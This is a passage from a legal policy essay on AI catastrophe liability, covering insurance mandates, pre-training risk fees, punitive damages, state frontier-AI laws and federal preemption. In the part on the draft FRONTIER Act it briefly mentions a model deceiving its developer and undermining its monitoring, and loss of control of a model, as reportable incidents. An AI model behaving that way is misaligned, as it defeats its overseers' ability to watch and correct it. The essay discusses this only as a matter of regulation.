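In a later article, Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that an insurance requirement covering many firms and many small harms, with limits of around $100 million, would achieve little because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He prefers a requirement that applies only to the few developers at the frontier, sets a minimum of about $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, and bars developers from using subsidiaries to insure themselves.

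Insurers told him that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make existing insurers cover them jointly if the developers did not. If the same rates held, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year.

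Nobody has loss records to use in pricing an AI catastrophe. Trout answers that insurers can still refuse cover to a developer that skips basic precautions and charge more to companies that operate at a larger scale. This seems right, but a premium based on scale rewards a company for doing less rather than for being more careful.

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability itself. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. If the developer is liable regardless of fault, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence law, it might avoid liability by choosing the safer release, because a jury could find that it had taken reasonable care.

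Compulsory insurance would encourage only some precautions against disaster. An insurer whose policy stops at $2 billion would lose the same amount in any disaster that exceeds that limit, so it would have no reason to charge more for the risk of a worse one. It would reward precautions that made a disaster less likely, but not those that made a disaster smaller while leaving the loss above the limit.

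### A fee for risks that nobody can insure

For catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover, Trout would make the government the insurer of last resort. Developers would pay it a risk-based fee before each large training run. The federal government already backs terrorism insurance and has indemnified nuclear plants for a fee. That fee depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so, as Trout points out, it gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully.

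To set the fee, a government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do and survey experts every year or so on how likely each one is. Trout would pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards an answer that proves more common than the group predicted. In theory, respondents who expect most others to answer honestly earn the most by doing so too. Developers would take part, but the agency could ignore a company's own answers when setting that company's fee. Even honest answers cannot settle the experts' disagreement about extinction.

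The fee could also be enormous. At $10 million per life, a training run with a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction would incur $80 billion in fees. The same calculation could make Weil's punitive damages too large for a company to pay, but the company would owe them only after its model had hurt someone, whereas a fee it couldn't afford would keep it from training the model.

Lawmakers who thought an $80 billion fee amounted to a ban could charge 1 percent of it. The developer would pay $800 million and could save $400 million by halving the risk. That is a weaker incentive than the full fee, but unlike the incentive from an award the developer can't pay, it does not disappear when the risk gets large.

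Whether a careful developer would pay less depends on the survey questions. Trout mentions individual fees, but his sample question is about the probability of a disaster from any model trained with a given amount of computing power. Unless the survey also covered safeguards, two companies that used the same amount would pay the same fee even if one was more careful. Trout criticizes the nuclear fee for the same flaw.

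He would spend the money on safety research, using a formula that favours projects with several backers. The formula adds the square roots of the private contributions to a project, then squares the total to set the project's funding. A single company's $1 million gift would get no extra money, while four companies giving $250,000 each would bring the project's funding to $4 million. This gives rival companies a reason to pay for research that helps them all.

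Trout admits that a government could not pay after an extinction either, so for that risk the scheme is a tax rather than insurance. A tax doesn't require a plaintiff, exposure or injury, so it is the simplest way to charge for a risk everyone shares, but it gives the people at risk no claim of their own.

### Weil's requests

Gabriel Weil's proposal would require less legislative change because it leaves the injury rule in place. According to the abstract of his article, Weil wants statutes that announce before the first case that strict liability and punitive damages are available, send part of any punitive damages to an AI safety fund, and require developers to insure the training and deployment of advanced systems.

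Several states already take a share of punitive damages. Indiana, for example, sends three-quarters of each award to a fund for victims of violent crime. If a state took the same share of the $2 billion award in Weil's clinical trial example, the hundred patients would still get $5 million each on top of their $100,000. Defendants would complain that the state profits from large verdicts, and a legislature could reduce that worry by having an independent body spend the money.

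Advance notice costs the government nothing, and developers could start taking more care immediately. Some states would have to do more. Virginia, for instance, caps punitive damages at $350,000 in every case, so it would have to exempt AI cases.

| Obstacle in court | Smallest change | Closest existing law | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with a toxic substance | Count an AI agent's intrusion into a system the plaintiff depends on | Vermont's monitoring statute; data breach laws | Unpredictable liability | Only people linked to an actual intrusion qualify |
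| Risk too small for any one plaintiff | Let anyone seek an order against a danger to the public | RCRA citizen suits | Someone will call every model dangerous | Notice, priority for the government, and an official finding first |
| No medical test that helps | Make the developer pay for precautions that officials order | Price-Anderson evacuations | Officials may overreact | The official must act reasonably on a particular event |
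| A near miss does little damage | Strict liability, compulsory insurance and fines | Nuclear insurance and fines | Insurers cannot price the risk | They can refuse cover to careless developers |
| Loss too large for anyone to pay | A fee before training | Nuclear indemnity fees | Experts disagree about the risk | Even a small fraction of the full fee rewards caution |

### How far the AI laws go

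California came close to letting the state sue over risk alone. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in August 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a very large model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Earlier versions gave the attorney general wider power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. After objections from the industry, legislators limited the main penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could still seek a court order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

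New York enacted a similar ban and repealed it before it took effect. The RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version dropped this prohibition and a requirement for annual independent audits. The governor signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

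The remaining duties concern disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and must not make false or misleading statements (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Atleson calls the original duty to put safeguards in place "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. A plaintiff could have used a breach of the safeguard duty as evidence of negligence, but a developer can accurately describe a weak safety plan without breaking the law.

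Other US laws and bills differ in who can enforce them and whether anyone must be hurt first.

| Law or bill | Who may sue | For what | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Attorney general | Penalties, damages or a court order for breaking safety duties | Not for an order; the main penalties required harm or an imminent threat |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Attorney general; whistleblowers over retaliation | Penalties of up to $1 million for failing to publish, report or tell the truth | No |
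| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Attorney general | Breach of the duties to publish and report | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Presumably the state | Breach of duties that include independent audits | No |
| Federal AI LEAD Act (bill) | Injured people; US and state attorneys general | Defective AI products | Yes, for private plaintiffs |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits provide, without a lawsuit, some of what a plaintiff suing over AI risk would ask a court to order. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would by contrast treat AI systems as products, which would help people whom a chatbot has hurt but not people who are only at risk.

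None of the state laws enacted so far appears to let a person sue for being put at risk, though California's might do so indirectly. Courts there let private plaintiffs sue under the Unfair Competition Law over breaches of statutes they cannot enforce directly, so someone who lost money because a developer hid an incident might get a court order enforcing SB 53's rules. No court has decided whether SB 53 allows this.

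A provision of the original RAISE Act suggests a simpler step. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that it required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In *Berry*, the Illinois Supreme Court held that an increased risk is not an injury, but a legislature can still attach consequences to such a risk. For example, it could require the developer to pay for an independent inspection after every such report.

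### What Congress might override

Federal law could preempt, or override, much of this. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act came soon after a White House executive order that aimed to curb state AI laws. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law, so supporters of preemption need Congress to act.

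In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would set federal rules on catastrophic risk and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

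Rep. Trahan's bill *The FRONTIER Act* (July 2026 text) counts some events as critical safety incidents even if no one is hurt. These include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and deception by a model that undermines its developer's monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Senate negotiators went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. The blocking power would give the government more than any tort plaintiff could hope to win. These proposals compete with many others for Congress's attention. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counts dozens of AI bills across the two chambers. Apparently none of these proposals had become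 law by early December.

Whether a federal ban on state AI regulation also blocked tort claims would depend on its wording. In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on state "requirements" for cigarette advertising also blocked some smokers' claims for damages. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a case about a boat engine without a propeller guard, it held that a federal ban on any state "law or regulation" did not block such claims.

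A federal ban on state laws "targeting" AI development would probably leave ordinary negligence and medical monitoring claims in place, because they apply to every industry. It would probably preempt a state statute written to give people a claim against AI developers. A state could reduce that risk by writing the statute to cover all automated systems that enter other people's computers, whatever technology they use. Alternatively, Congress could add a clause to the ban that preserves state liability law.

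### Whether liability would stop companies from looking

Ramakrishnan worries, as he did in earlier work with van der Merwe and Anderljung, that liability discourages developers from investigating risks. A company that tests its model and finds a problem creates evidence of what the model can do and what the company knew, and that evidence can lead to punitive damages. Makers of drugs and cars feel the same pressure, but regulators require them to test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks the lack of a comparable regulator for AI makes the problem worse, because the public depends on developers to identify the risks.

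He gives the example of a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the company keeps the model on its own servers, its logs may later show that an attacker used it. If it publishes the weights, victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. The company is therefore less likely to lose a lawsuit if it chooses the more dangerous option.

A right to sue over risk would strengthen the objection that liability discourages testing. At present, an alarming test result matters in a tort case only if someone later gets hurt. Under an endangerment statute, the result could be enough to start a suit, so a company could avoid the suit by never running the test.

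Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to penalize developers for remaining ignorant of the risks they create. A developer that injured someone would pay extra damages if it had not disclosed the incident, had not taken reasonable steps to discover it, or had not hired credible outsiders to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, a company's officers and directors would be personally liable if it had no such investigators, or if it had left out a precaution that its peers were using and that might have prevented the disaster.

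He doubts that these measures would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to have the legal power to check companies' work beforehand. His doubt is well founded for the largest catastrophes, because these penalties all depend on someone winning a lawsuit after the harm.

Lawmakers can also reduce the legal risk of candour. Plaintiffs in a suit for damages may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on plane crashes as evidence. In 1998, when companies feared that their computers would fail at the turn of the century, Congress barred plaintiffs from using many of the companies' disclosures about the problem as proof that what they disclosed was true. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from suits for sharing information about cyber threats in the ways it allows. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for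 3 Years* (2026) reports that the June House draft would extend that law through fiscal 2035.

An AI statute could similarly stop plaintiffs from using a developer's incident report against it, while still letting them demand the test results, logs and emails behind the report. If those records were protected too, injured people would lose the best evidence, since most of it is inside the company. California's SB 53 protects incident reports only from public records requests. This keeps them from journalists and competitors but does not stop a court from ordering the company to hand over its copy.

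Protecting the report encourages a company to disclose what it has found but not to run tests, because plaintiffs could still obtain the test results. Lawmakers would have to pair the protection with a duty to test, such as the Illinois audit requirement. They could also withdraw the protection from any report that omitted something the company knew.

Endangerment suits would need one more rule, because a developer's own finding of danger would supply the plaintiff's case. The rule could be based on the 90-day notice period in the waste law. A developer that promptly reported such a finding would have 90 days to fix the problem before anyone could sue, while a developer that concealed it could be sued immediately.
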